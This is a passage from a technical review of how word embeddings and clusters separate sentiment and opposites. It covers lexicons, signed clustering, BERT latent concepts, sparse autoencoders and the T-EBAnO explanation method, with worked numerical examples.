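This result is compatible with ordinary clustering failing to separate opposites. The embeddings contain the difference between opposites, but finding the relevant directions requires labelled examples. Before the transformation, synonyms and antonyms in Samenko and colleagues' training data had about the same range of cosine similarities.

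More recently, Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, looked for such directions in 11 transformer models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Korun used k-means to sort each model's static input vectors into 40 clusters and looked for clusters that contained at least two antonym pairs from a list of 231. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's gives the direction of the difference for each pair. The main direction of these differences is the cluster's polarity axis. In the two-dimensional example, it is the second coordinate. Korun then calculated

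polarity coupling = spread of the words along the axis / average distance of the words from the cluster's centre

Each model's average was between 0.87 and 1.11, and Korun interprets values near 1 as a sign that the axis is a dominant feature of the cluster. If so, opposites share clusters in transformer models too, but lie towards opposite ends.

The evidence is fairly limited. Each average covers only 3 to 11 clusters, and Korun did not test other numbers of clusters or any model above 1.5 billion parameters. The paper also reports no comparison with randomly paired words, which might produce large values too, because the method derives the axis from differences between words in the cluster.

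### Sentiment lexicons and seed words

The most direct way to separate praise from criticism is to look the words up in a sentiment lexicon, a list of words with sentiment labels or scores. *Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020) gives "delighted" as an example of a positive word, "death" and "shout" as negative and "furniture" as neutral. Some words, such as "terrible", are negative by definition, while others, such as "death", only have negative associations. Hand-compiled lexicons usually have a few thousand entries. Automatic methods can cover hundreds of thousands of words and short phrases, often with a score for the strength of each association.

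An analyst can use a lexicon to divide a mixed cluster into positive, negative and neutral parts. This doesn't work for words missing from the lexicon, especially slang, misspellings and technical terms. One solution is to label a few words whose sentiment is obvious, called seed words, and spread those labels to nearby words in the embedding.

*Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (2016) does this with a network of words. The method links each word to its nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight of arccos(−cos(u, v)), which is π minus the angle between the two vectors. A smaller angle therefore means a stronger link. Scores then spread through the network by repeated use of the formula

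new p = βTp + (1 − β)s

Here p contains a score for every word, all equal at first. T contains the link weights, scaled so that words with many links do not dominate. The list s divides a total of 1 equally among the seed words and gives 0 to all others. In each round, a word gets a share β of its new score from its neighbours and the rest from s, so a lower β keeps the result closer to the seed labels. The procedure runs once with positive seeds and once with negative seeds, and comparing a word's two scores shows whether the word is more positive or more negative.

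The method still depends on the original embedding, in which opposites are close. Suppose the network contains only "good", "bad" and "great", with "good" as the positive seed and "bad" as the negative one. Let the cosine similarity be 0.9 for "good" and "bad", 0.8 for "good" and "great", and 0.6 for "bad" and "great". The link weights are then 2.69, 2.50 and 2.21. The method scales each weight by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two words' total weights. With β = 0.5, "great" gets a score of 0.201 from the positive seed and 0.191 from the negative one. This correctly makes it positive, but the margin is so narrow that a small error in the similarities could reverse the result. A real network has many more words and several seeds on each side (ten, for example), so a word's label does not depend on just two links.

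Yang, Gao and colleagues (2020) extended a list of seeds more crudely in *CrowdTSC*. They paid people online to pick the words that mattered most for the sentiment of sample texts, clustered the vocabulary, and added every word from any cluster that contained a chosen word. In their illustration, the seeds "excellent", "cold" and "interesting" produce a list of 18 words. This is reasonable for their purpose of finding words that matter for sentiment in either direction. It would be a bad way to label words as positive or negative, because the seed "good" would make everything in its cluster positive, including "bad".

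### Training an embedding on sentiment

Another approach is to train the vectors on sentiment from the start rather than repair the clusters afterwards. Tang and colleagues trained theirs on 10 million tweets from April 2013, half with positive emoticons like ":)" and half with negative ones like ":(". The emoticons served as sentiment labels, which were unreliable but didn't have to be added by hand. "Today is a great day" and "today is an awful day" have almost the same words around the adjective, but they usually come with different emoticons.

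The program takes a short phrase from a tweet, such as "a great day", and makes a corrupted copy by replacing the middle word with a random one, for example "a gravel day". A small neural network gives each version a context score and a sentiment score. Training adjusts the network and the word vectors to reduce the total loss:

loss = α × context loss + (1 − α) × sentiment loss

The context loss is zero if the real phrase's context score is at least 1 higher than the corrupted phrase's. This part resembles negative sampling in word2vec and makes the vectors reflect how words are used. The sentiment loss is

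max(0, 1 − δf(t) + δf(t′))

where f(t) is the sentiment score of the real phrase, f(t′) is that of the corrupted phrase, and δ is 1 for a positive tweet and −1 for a negative tweet. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is 0.5 in a positive tweet and 1.5 in a negative one. Training on positive tweets therefore raises the phrase's score relative to the corrupted copy's, and training on negative tweets lowers it. Words that occur mostly in happy tweets move away from words that occur mostly in unhappy ones.

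Tang and colleagues used the vectors to classify tweets as positive or negative and measured performance by macro-F1, which averages the scores for positive and negative tweets. Word2vec vectors trained on the same tweets scored 73.21, and the new vectors scored 83.70. Adding vectors for two-word and three-word phrases raised this to 84.98, about the same as the 84.73 of a leading system that used sentiment lexicons and many hand-designed features. The vectors performed best when the two losses had roughly equal weight, and performance dropped sharply when the sentiment loss had no weight.

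For each word in a sentiment lexicon, Tang and colleagues also took the 100 closest other words in the lexicon and counted how many had the same sentiment. The share was 66.22 per cent for word2vec and 77.30 per cent for the new vectors. They put the chance level at 50 per cent, but the lexicon has twice as many negative words as positive ones, so random neighbours would share a word's sentiment about 55 per cent of the time. Word2vec was therefore not much better than chance. The new vectors were clearly better, but almost a quarter of the neighbours still had the opposite sentiment, so clusters of these vectors would probably be somewhat mixed.

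Nguyen and colleagues used dictionaries instead of emoticons. They added a term to skip-gram's training objective that takes account of antonyms, using 363,309 synonym pairs and 38,423 antonym pairs from WordNet and the online dictionary Wordnik. They tested the vectors on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity. The ratings distinguish words that mean the same, such as "coast" and "shore", from words that are only associated, such as "clothes" and "closet". The correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.38 for ordinary skip-gram to 0.59.

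The new vectors also ranked synonyms above antonyms more often. The probability that a random synonym pair had a higher cosine similarity than a random antonym pair rose from 0.64 to 0.90 for adjectives and from 0.66 to 0.72 for nouns. The paper doesn't say whether the test pairs were absent from the dictionaries, so some of this improvement may come from pairs the program had already used.

However, being antonyms is not the same as having opposite sentiments. Antonym lists separate some words that a sentiment explanation could keep together, such as "formal" and "informal", neither of which is generally praise. They also miss some words that it needs to separate. For example, a dictionary may not list "delightful" and "tedious" as antonyms, even though their sentiments are opposite.

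### Adjusting finished vectors

Retraining an embedding requires a large collection of text. *Refining Word Embeddings for Sentiment Analysis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) instead adjusts existing vectors, such as those from word2vec or GloVe. It moves each word closer to words that are similar in both meaning and sentiment, and further from words with a different sentiment.

In a simplified example with invented vectors, "good" is (5, 1), "great" is (5, 3), "bad" is (5, −1) and "awful" is (5, −3). Moving "good" halfway towards "great" puts it at (5, 2), and moving "bad" halfway towards "awful" puts it at (5, −2). The cosine similarity of "good" and "bad" falls from 0.92 to 0.72. The first coordinate does not change, so both words are still recognisable as judgements of quality.

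Yu and colleagues report that the adjusted vectors improved sentiment classification on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews. The vectors improved classification with both simple positive or negative labels and finer grades, and did better than earlier sentiment embeddings.

These embeddings all use emoticons, dictionaries or lexicons to separate praise from criticism. The resulting clusters, like any made outside the classifier, are therefore not evidence of how the classifier treats the words.

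### Signed clustering

Sedoc and colleagues change the clustering and leave the vectors as they are. They connect words in a network, basing the strength of each link on how close the two words' vectors are, but make the links between antonyms negative. The clustering then tends to group words joined by positive links and separate those joined by negative ones.

Take four words with these invented similarities:

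- 0.9 for good–bad and great–awful
- 0.8 for good–great and bad–awful
- 0.6 for good–awful and great–bad

An ordinary clustering method splits the network so that the links it cuts have the smallest total weight. Splitting the words into {good, bad} and {great, awful} cuts two links of 0.8 and two of 0.6, for a total of 2.8. Splitting them by sentiment, into {good, great} and {bad, awful}, cuts two links of 0.9 and two of 0.6, for a total of 3.0. The method therefore produces the first split, which keeps the opposites together.

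Now suppose a thesaurus lists good–bad and great–awful as antonyms, so both 0.9 links become −0.9. A simple signed cost adds the positive links that a division cuts to the strengths of the negative links that it keeps. The division by sentiment cuts only two positive links, each 0.6, and keeps no negative ones, so its cost is 1.2. The other division still cuts positive links totaling 2.8 and keeps two negative links of strength 0.9, so its cost is 4.6.

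| Division | Ordinary cut | Simple signed cost | Normalised signed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| {good, bad} and {great, awful} | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.78 |
| {good, great} and {bad, awful} | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.30 |
| {good, awful} and {great, bad} | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.48 |

The last column uses the formula that Sedoc and colleagues actually minimise:

Σ [cut(A) + 2 links⁻(A)] / vol(A), with the sum running over all clusters A

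Here cut(A) is the total strength of the links between A and the other clusters, ignoring their signs. The term links⁻(A) is the strength of the negative links inside A, counting each link twice. The volume, vol(A), is the total strength of all links to A's words, again counting links inside A twice.

Dividing by the volume prevents the method from splitting off single words. In the ordinary network, separating "good" from the other three words gives a cut of only 2.3, less than any division into two pairs. But "good" has a volume of 2.3, so the normalised cut is 2.3/2.3 + 2.3/6.9 = 1.33, higher than the 1.22 for {good, bad} and {great, awful}.

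The normalised formula differs from the simple cost in another way, because it also charges for cutting negative links, though only half as much as for keeping them. In the four-word example, every pair of words has a volume of 4.6, and the formula reduces to

(2/4.6) × (simple signed cost + 1.8)

where 1.8 is the total strength of the negative links. That total is the same for every division, so the two costs rank the three divisions in the same order. With clusters of unequal volume, the rankings may differ.

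A real vocabulary has too many possible divisions to check them all. The program uses a form of spectral clustering, as Kłopotek and colleagues did for tweets, but computes the coordinates from the signed links. In the four-word example, the first coordinate is the same for "good" and "great" and has the opposite sign for "bad" and "awful".

### Did signed clustering work?

Signed clustering left fewer than five antonym pairs or clusters for each embedding in a check on 27,081 words with a thesaurus the program had not used. Negative links explain only part of the improvement over k-means. Ordinary normalised cuts, with settings chosen to suit the thesauri, already reduced the number of antonym pairs by about 90 per cent, to a level no different from random grouping.

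Sedoc and colleagues also tested whether words with very similar meanings ended up in the same cluster, using the 120 SimLex-999 pairs rated above 8 out of 10 for similarity. Adding thesaurus information raised the share of pairs clustered together from 36 to 67 per cent for word2vec and from 33 to 58 per cent for GloVe. It lowered the share from 23 to 12 per cent for Eigenwords and from 7 to 5 per cent for GloCon.

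This test is a poor measure of how well a method separates opposites, because it contains only pairs of similar words, and a single cluster containing the whole vocabulary would score 100 per cent. Looking the pairs up in the combined thesauri scored 90 per cent without any clustering, and 96 per cent when combined with the word2vec clusters. The clusters are more useful for words that thesauri leave out, or for reducing the weight of rare senses, such as "rich" as a synonym of "absurd".

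Sedoc and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the signed clusters to predict sentiment, using film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. With word2vec, it was right 83.6 per cent of the time, compared with 81.2 per cent for a classifier that used the average of a sentence's word2vec vectors and 81.8 per cent for one based on a bag of words. A convolutional neural network, which can use word order, was right 88.1 per cent of the time. With GloCon, the signed clusters gave an accuracy of only 57.2 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent from averaging the vectors.

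These results show that clusters can preserve most of the information a simple sentiment classifier needs, at least with a suitable embedding. The comparison didn't include a classifier trained on unsigned clusters, so we can't tell how much the negative links contributed.

### What sentiment categories leave out

Even a perfect division of words into positive and negative would misrepresent many sentences, most obviously those with negation. Mohammad compares "was good", "may be good" and "was not good", which express different opinions, but counting positive words gives all three the same score. Giving phrases their own vectors helps with short expressions, and Tang and colleagues' method can learn that "not bad" is mild praise. But their phrases have at most three words, so "not a particularly good film" is too long. Some opinions contain no sentiment words, as in Mohammad's example "Another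 Monday, and another week working my tail off."

A word's sentiment can also depend on what it describes. "Cold" is usually positive when it describes a beer and negative when it describes a waiter. Mohammad gives the example of "hug", which is affectionate when a mother hugs her daughter and neutral when a pipeline hugs a border. Training a separate embedding and lexicon for each domain solves part of this problem, because "cold" could then be positive in reviews of refrigerators and negative in reviews of hotel rooms. It doesn't help with restaurant reviews, where the beer and the waiter may appear in the same sentence. The lexicon would give "cold" a single score, perhaps close to neutral, which would be wrong for both.

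The subject of a text can cause similar errors. "Death" is a negative word in Mohammad's example, but "a moving film about death" is praise. If a cluster of negative words puts "death", "war" and "grief" with "awful" and "tedious", an explanation based on it will not distinguish films about sad subjects from badly made films.

Grouping by sentiment alone discards differences of topic. "Delicious", "punctual" and "hilarious" are all positive, but they describe food, timekeeping and comedy. If they all belong to one positive cluster, a restaurant owner can't tell whether a classifier responded to praise of the cooking or of the service. Dividing each topic by sentiment preserves this information, with "delicious, tasty" in one cluster and "bland, stale" in another. Signed clustering allows this because words on the same topic still have positive links unless they are antonyms. However, this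 division produces more and smaller clusters, and a word with the wrong sentiment label distorts a cluster of five words more than a cluster of five hundred.

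## What do clusters from inside a language model contain, and who names them?

Inside a language model, each occurrence of "cold" has its own vector, so a clustering algorithm can group the "cold" in "cold beer" with "refreshing" and the "cold" in "cold waiter" with "rude". Because these clusters, called latent concepts, are made from the model's own vectors, they are evidence of how the model arranges words, though not yet of how it uses them.

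### Clustering word occurrences in BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, took 250,000 random sentences, about 5 million words, from a collection of 2018 news stories. Ward's method needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors, so they dropped words that occurred only once or more than ten times, as well as grammatical words like "the". This left about 210,000 occurrences of fairly rare words, which may be one reason so many of the clusters contain names.

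They ran the sentences through BERT and saved the vector for each word occurrence at every layer. Where BERT had split a word into fragments, they averaged the fragments' vectors. They then used Ward's method to group each layer's vectors into 1,000 clusters, with an average of about 210 occurrences per cluster. The elbow and silhouette methods had not reliably determined the number of clusters, so they chose 1,000 because it avoided both clusters of more than 1,000 occurrences and large numbers of clusters with fewer than five different words.

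People then judged 279 randomly chosen clusters from the final layer. Three annotators saw the words along with the sentences they came from, and answered two questions:

- Is the cluster meaningful?
- Would it still be meaningful if combined with its sibling, the neighbouring cluster in the tree of merges?

### What the annotators found

The annotators found 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1 per cent) meaningful. With a random sample of this size, the share among all 1,000 clusters is probably between 83 and 91 per cent. Of the 187 pairs of siblings they judged, 142 formed a meaningful larger group.

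Annotators agreed on the first question with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each annotator called 87 per cent of clusters meaningful, two of them would agree on about 78 per cent by chance, and a kappa of 0.61 would mean they agreed on about 91 per cent.

Dalvi and colleagues used a generous standard for "meaningful", counting any group with a recognisable linguistic relation, such as words that begin with "anti". The 87 per cent would also be more informative next to a figure for random groups of words, because people are good at finding something in common between almost any set of things.

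The annotators used 174 different labels, and a cluster could have several. Of these labels, 152 were about meaning, 11 about the written form of words (such as hyphens or capital letters), 10 about word structure (such as superlatives) and one about position in the sentence. These are counts of labels rather than clusters, so they reflect the variety of themes but don't establish that most clusters were about meaning.

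Some of the themes were very specific. One cluster contained places in Germany, and others separated land animals, sea animals and flying animals. Two sibling clusters consisted of decimal numbers, but one had percentages, as in "9.6%", and the other had sums of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros", a distinction that a static embedding couldn't make.

In many clusters, the words shared both a spelling pattern and a grammatical role. One cluster contained hyphenated adjectives, and another contained superlatives ending in "-est". People can't tell from the list alone whether such a cluster formed because of spelling, grammar or both, so an explanation that picks one may pick the wrong one.

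### When does a cluster match a category?

People can't label every cluster in every layer of several models. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, therefore compared clusters automatically with categories that linguists had already defined. These included parts of speech, word endings, capitalisation, WordNet's groups of meanings, and LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words by psychological theme. A cluster C matches a category Z if

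(number of words in both C and Z) / (number of words in C) ≥ θ

where the threshold θ was 90 per cent.

A cluster might contain the ten words "warmer", "colder", "wetter", "drier", "windier", "cloudier", "sunnier", "milder", "hotter" and "thunder". The first nine are comparative adjectives and "thunder" is a noun.

| Category | Words in the cluster | Share | Match at 90%? | Match at 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
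| Comparative adjective | 9 | 90% | yes | no |
| Ends in "-er" | 10 | 100% | yes | yes |
| Noun | 1 | 10% | no | no |

The cluster matches two categories, comparatives and words ending in "-er". If "weather" replaced "milder", only eight of the ten words would be comparatives and the cluster would no longer match that category, but all ten would still end in "-er". A person would probably call this cluster "weather", but the rule can produce that name only if someone has supplied a list of weather words.

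The formula printed in Sajjad and colleagues' paper divides by the size of the category instead of the size of the cluster, so no small cluster could match a large category. If the text contained 300 different comparatives, for example, the share would be 9/300, or 3 per cent. This is probably a slip, since Dalvi and colleagues, who used the same rule, describe it as a share of the cluster. However, Dalvi and colleagues count occurrences rather than different words, which can change the result. If "thunder" occurred ten times in the cluster and each comparative once, only 9 of 19 occurrences would be comparatives.

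In BERT's final layer, 30 per cent of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, 23 per cent matched a type of capitalisation, 3.9 per cent matched WordNet and 1.5 per cent matched LIWC. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the part-of-speech figure rose to 50 per cent. Many clusters therefore combine related parts of speech, such as several verb forms, within one broad class.

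Sajjad and colleagues applied the rule to all layers of seven models. The share of clusters that matched at least one category ranged from 43.6 per cent in XLNet to 72.4 per cent in XLM-RoBERTa. XLM-RoBERTa handles many languages and splits words into smaller fragments. Many of its clusters matched only because their words shared a sequence of letters, so its higher figure doesn't mean that its clusters are easier to understand.

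The clusters differed fairly consistently by layer. In the lowest layers, many contained words that shared letters or belonged to the same WordNet or LIWC category, such as family relations. Grammatical categories were more common in the middle and upper layers, where the vectors contain more information from the surrounding words. A statement about "BERT's concepts" is therefore incomplete without the layer they came from.

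Clusters that match no category can still make sense. One combined countries with their related adjectives, and another contained several forms of verbs with similar meanings. Sajjad and colleagues report that a combination of three categories can account for most of the unmatched clusters. This result is weak because allowing combinations makes matching much easier. For example, "noun, verb or adjective" would fit almost any cluster from a sample without grammatical words.

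### What fine-tuning changes

The BERT in these experiments had only learned to predict missing words. To turn it into a classifier, programmers fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, compared clusters before and after fine-tuning for three tasks:

- deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative
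- detecting hate speech
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither

They used BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT, with 600 clusters per layer and a stricter threshold of 95 per cent.

After fine-tuning, the lower layers kept many of their old clusters, but the overlap decreased in higher layers and vanished near the top. Fine-tuning BERT for sentiment reduced the share of clusters that matched a part of speech from 17.6 to 11.2 per cent across all layers, and to less than 5 per cent in the last ones. The change depends on the task. When Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, the share reached about 84 per cent in some layers, compared with at most 23 per cent before.

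They also checked whether clusters matched the task's classes. They called a cluster positive or negative if at least 95 per cent of its word occurrences came from sentences with that label, and neutral otherwise. Before fine-tuning, all clusters were neutral. After fine-tuning for sentiment, the upper layers contained many positive and negative clusters, and the hate speech models showed the same pattern. This is very unlikely to be chance, because if half the sentences were positive and the occurrences were independent, a cluster of ten occurrences would be entirely positive about once in a thousand times.

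A positive cluster may contain ordinary words that appeared near praise as well as words of praise, so it is less like a sentiment lexicon than its name suggests. Each word takes the label of its sentence, so "film" counts as positive in "a superb film" and as negative in "a dreary film". Because upper-layer vectors include information from the whole sentence, fine-tuning could separate these two occurrences even though "film" itself expresses no opinion.

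The clusters did not match the classes in the task that compares two sentences. Durrani and colleagues suggest that this task depends on the relation between the sentences, whereas single words can be strong clues to sentiment or hate speech. For example, you can't tell from the word "asleep" alone whether "The man is asleep" follows from another sentence.

To test whether these clusters affect predictions, Durrani and colleagues added single words from them to the start of sentences that the model had assigned to the opposite class. For each class, they used the five clusters that had been most effective on a separate set of sentences. Words from negative clusters changed between 41 and 44 per cent of BERT's positive predictions to negative, depending on the layer the clusters came from. For ALBERT, the figure was between 69 and 77 per cent. In the hate speech task, words from toxic clusters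 changed up to 91.5 per cent of ALBERT's "not toxic" predictions to "toxic", but words from non-toxic clusters never changed a prediction from "toxic" to "not toxic".

Durrani and colleagues conclude that the models are fragile and rely heavily on individual words. Their experiment shows that adding these words can change the output, which a readable list alone can't show. But a harmless sentence may become hateful when a racial slur is added at the start, so not every changed prediction is a mistake. The added word also gets a new vector in its new sentence, and this vector might not belong to the original cluster, so the test is better evidence about the words than about the clusters.

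### Who decides what a cluster is called?

One of the clusters that Dalvi and colleagues found contains "Moms", "Mothers", "Granny", "Aunt", "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". They call it "feminine roles" and treat it as a sign of bias, because the sentences these words come from don't indicate whether the people are women. The cluster also contains "housekeeping", from a headline praising welfare staff for "good housekeeping". The name "family and household" would fit all of these words, including "housekeeping", without implying anything about gender. BERT may well have the bias, but we can't tell from the list alone, and a reader who sees only the name "feminine roles" won't know that another name was possible.

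*ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotation platform behind this work. The platform displays each cluster as a word cloud, with more frequent words in larger type, and provides the original sentences and a web search for unfamiliar names. The main advantage of human annotation is that people can recognise themes no one has listed in advance. However, the platform also suggests labels based on existing categories, which saves work but may lead annotators to accept "adjective" when they would otherwise have noticed "weather". Human annotation is also costly, which is why Dalvi and colleagues had people label only about a quarter of one layer.

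Naming clusters by existing categories takes little effort and is repeatable, but the names can only come from a fixed list. For the cluster of mothers and nannies, the best match might be "noun", which is correct but nearly useless. Labels from WordNet and LIWC can also be wrong for words with several meanings, because both assign categories without using the sentence. For parts of speech and other grammatical labels, the researchers used classifiers built on BERT. If BERT confuses two kinds of words, its clusters and the labels could share the error, and the match would look better than it is.

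A knowledge hierarchy offers many more names. Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, used Wikipedia's categories, which have 37 entries at the top level, 706 at the next and 3,467 at the third. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the name of every category through the model to get a vector for it.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between each of these vectors and the vector to be explained.
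3. Report the categories with the highest similarities.

The program can keep the list short by starting with the 37 broad categories and repeatedly adding subcategories of whichever one fits the texts best. For "This is now a very contagious virus", the top results were "viruses", "disease outbreaks" and "virus taxonomy".

The results can differ between models. For "FC Barcelona", the model SBERT gave "government of Spain", "Spanish people" and "Catalan culture", but nothing about sport. The omission seems to come from the model rather than the naming method, because SBERT's vector for "FC Barcelona" was also closer to "politics in Spain" than to the name of an American football team. A model based on RoBERTa gave "teams", "sport by city" and "saints". "Saints" may come from teams with that word in their name, but it would confuse anyone who saw it in an explanation.

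Simhi and Markovitch point out that readable names can be worthless. If a program assigned a random English word to each dimension of an embedding, a classifier trained on the renamed dimensions would make exactly the same predictions, but readers would learn nothing from the names.

They therefore tested whether the names carried information about the model. Three graduate students saw only the top three categories for a text and had to choose between two possible classes. A classifier trained on the model's vectors had labelled at least half of the texts in each test correctly and the rest incorrectly. The students' majority choice matched the classifier's on 80 to 85 per cent of texts in two datasets, so the categories must often have reflected its mistakes as well as its successes. In the other two datasets, agreement was only 65 per cent. Someone guessing at random on 20 texts would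 agree with the classifier at least that often about one time in eight.

This method is a poor choice for sentiment. Simhi and Markovitch tested it only on topics because their Wikipedia categories lack the concepts needed for sentiment analysis. The method always returns the nearest categories, however far away they are, so the cluster "superb, brilliant, masterful" would get a name that has little to do with praise.

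The method was designed for texts, but it accepts any vector, so one could apply it to the centre of a cluster. This could introduce another error, because a name for the centre may not fit many of the members. Dalvi and colleagues found that assigning new word occurrences to the cluster with the nearest centre was inaccurate, because the clusters had irregular shapes.

Language models can also name clusters by writing a short description from their members. They aren't limited to a fixed list of labels and can label thousands of clusters. But a fluent description of the examples may be too broad, too narrow or wrong about the rest of the cluster. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on sparse autoencoders.

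### Letting one item carry several concepts

"Hilarious" is about comedy and also expresses praise, but an ordinary clustering algorithm has to put each of its occurrences in a single group. A sparse autoencoder can represent both properties. It is a small neural network that turns a vector x into a much longer list of numbers, a, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

a = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Va + c

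Training sets the numbers in W, V, b and c to make the rebuilt vector x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most of the numbers in a at zero. The function σ replaces negative values with zero. Each position in a is called a feature and has its own direction in V.

Suppose three features stand for comedy, food and praise, with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If "hilarious" has the vector (3, 0, 2), it scores 3 for comedy, 0 for food and 2 for praise. "Delicious", at (0, 3, 2), scores 3 for food and 2 for praise. The words share the praise feature but differ in the other two, so an explanation can include both the praise and the subject. If the autoencoder could use only one feature per word, it would rebuild "hilarious" as (3, 0, 0) and lose the praise.

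Real autoencoders have many more features than the original vectors have dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Training also doesn't use human concepts, so a feature, like a cluster, is only a possible concept until someone works out what activates it.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit, first released in December 2025, that uses such features to analyse text. The toolkit runs each document through Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and an autoencoder with 65,536 features. It keeps the highest value each feature reaches anywhere in the document. Each dimension of the resulting embedding has a name, such as "mentions of dogs".

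A language model writes these names after seeing ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't. The phrases without the feature help rule out names that are too broad. To check the names, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite chatbot responses in 13 known tones and looked for the features that became most common. Another language model compared the top five names with the true tone, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.80. For the "casual" tone, the top feature was named for slang and informal speech, but for "imaginative" it was named for groups gathering to share stories.

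### Grouping by style instead of topic

Ordinary embeddings of whole texts, often called dense embeddings, mix all properties of a text into the same numbers, and topic usually dominates. With named features, an analyst can discard the dimensions that have nothing to do with the question. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 written solutions to school maths problems, which they wanted to group by style of reasoning. They kept the 500 features whose names were most similar to "step by step reasoning" and recorded only whether each feature was present. The similarity of two solutions was then

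number of features in both / number of features in either

If one solution has features A, B and C and another has B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Spectral clustering used these similarities to form the groups.

The dense embedding grouped the solutions by subject: time and distance, money, and counting objects. An instruction-following embedding did the same, even though its instruction was to group them by reasoning style. The autoencoder grouped them by style. Solutions in one group used words like "First" and "Then", those in another used connecting words like "so" and "since", and those in a third went directly through the calculations.

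Jiang and colleagues then gave a language model only the descriptions of the groups and asked it to sort the solutions again. The table shows how many of each group's solutions the model put back in the same group.

| Embedding | Groups formed by | Solutions returned to their group |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | subject | 42%, 94% and 98% |
| Instruction-following | subject | 52%, 88% and 98% |
| Sparse autoencoder | style | 55%, 73% and 75% |

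The autoencoder's groups were the right kind for the question, but their descriptions fitted them less well than most of the subject groups' descriptions fitted theirs. This may be because styles overlap, since a solution can easily contain both "first" and "so". In a further test on 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style, the autoencoder separated each property more precisely than the other embeddings, which again grouped the paragraphs by topic.

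Jiang and colleagues' search for texts in which a model was "stuck in repetitive loop" also showed the difference between a text's subject and its other properties. Dense embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while the autoencoder returned one that repeated the French phrase "de la peur et" over and over.

These groups depend on the features' names, since an analyst who filters by "reasoning" will miss a relevant feature with a bad name. The features also depend on the autoencoder's training data, which here was chatbot conversations. They describe how Llama represents texts, not how another classifier does.

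### Features of whole sentences

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied an autoencoder directly to dense embeddings of 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. The embeddings came from E5, a model that gives each sentence a vector of 1,024 numbers. The autoencoder had 12,288 features but kept only the 32 largest for each sentence. Vectors rebuilt from those 32 features accounted for 92.6 per cent of the variation in the originals, so the features contain most of the information in a sentence's embedding.

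GPT-4o-mini named the features from the sentences that activated them most strongly. It was instructed to answer "Unlabelable" if the sentences had no clear common thread, an option the nearest-category method lacks. Shin and Kim report that most of the features they submitted got a coherent label. They had selected features whose directions were unusually distinct from the others, so the result may not hold for the rest.

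Distinct directions don't guarantee a single meaning either. One feature responded to a Dutch football club, a warship and a hero of the Trojan War, all called Ajax. Another, named "Critical Reception of Media", responded to both "overwhelming negative reviews" and a well-received album. That name is accurate, but the feature has the same defect as a cluster that contains both "good" and "bad", because it shows that a sentence is about reviews but not whether they were favourable.

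Shin and Kim also set individual features to zero and checked how search results changed. For a query about a record for the longest jump at the Olympic trials, removing the feature "Jumping Activities" brought up sentences about records in other sports. But a sentence about Mike Powell, the world record holder in the long jump, stayed in fourth place. Other features, such as those for records or athletes, may have kept it near the top, or the query may have still contained some information about jumping without that feature.

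## How do word clusters explain a single prediction?

The clusters described so far cover a whole vocabulary or a large collection of sentences. To explain why a classifier labelled one review as negative, a program has to connect clusters to that review and to the classifier's output. T-EBAnO groups the words within the review and measures how removing each group changes the output. LACOAT instead looks up which clusters of training examples the review resembles.

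### Grouping the words of one text

Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2021) introduced T-EBAnO (Text-Explaining BlAck-box mOdels) in *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* and tested it more fully in *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations* (2022). The program takes these steps:

1. Run the text through the classifier and save each word's vector at several layers.
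2. Combine these into one vector per word.
3. Shorten the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA).
4. Group the words with k-means.
5. Delete one group from the text, run the classifier again, and record how much the prediction changes. Repeat for every group.

For BERT, the program adds up each word's vectors from the last four of the twelve layers and averages the vectors of the fragments if BERT has split the word, which gives each word 768 numbers. PCA then finds the directions along which the vectors differ most and keeps only each word's position along those directions. For example, the vectors (1, 5.0), (4, 5.1) and (9, 4.9) differ almost entirely in the first coordinate, so one number per word would preserve nearly all the differences.

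Words in the same group have similar vectors inside the model, which Ventura and colleagues take as a sign that the words may influence the prediction in similar ways. Removing the group tests whether it influences the prediction.

### Measuring influence

Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to a class for the full text, and q the probability after the removal. T-EBAnO's influence index, nPIR (normalized Perturbation Influence Relation), is

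nPIR = s / (1 + |s|), where s = (p − q) × (p/q + q/p)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being negative, and removing a group of words lowers this to 0.3. Then s = 0.6 × (3 + 0.33) = 2, and the nPIR is 0.67. If the removal had raised the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the nPIR would be −0.67. The index is 0 when the probability doesn't change and approaches 1 when the removal brings the probability close to 0, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.03 gives 0.96.

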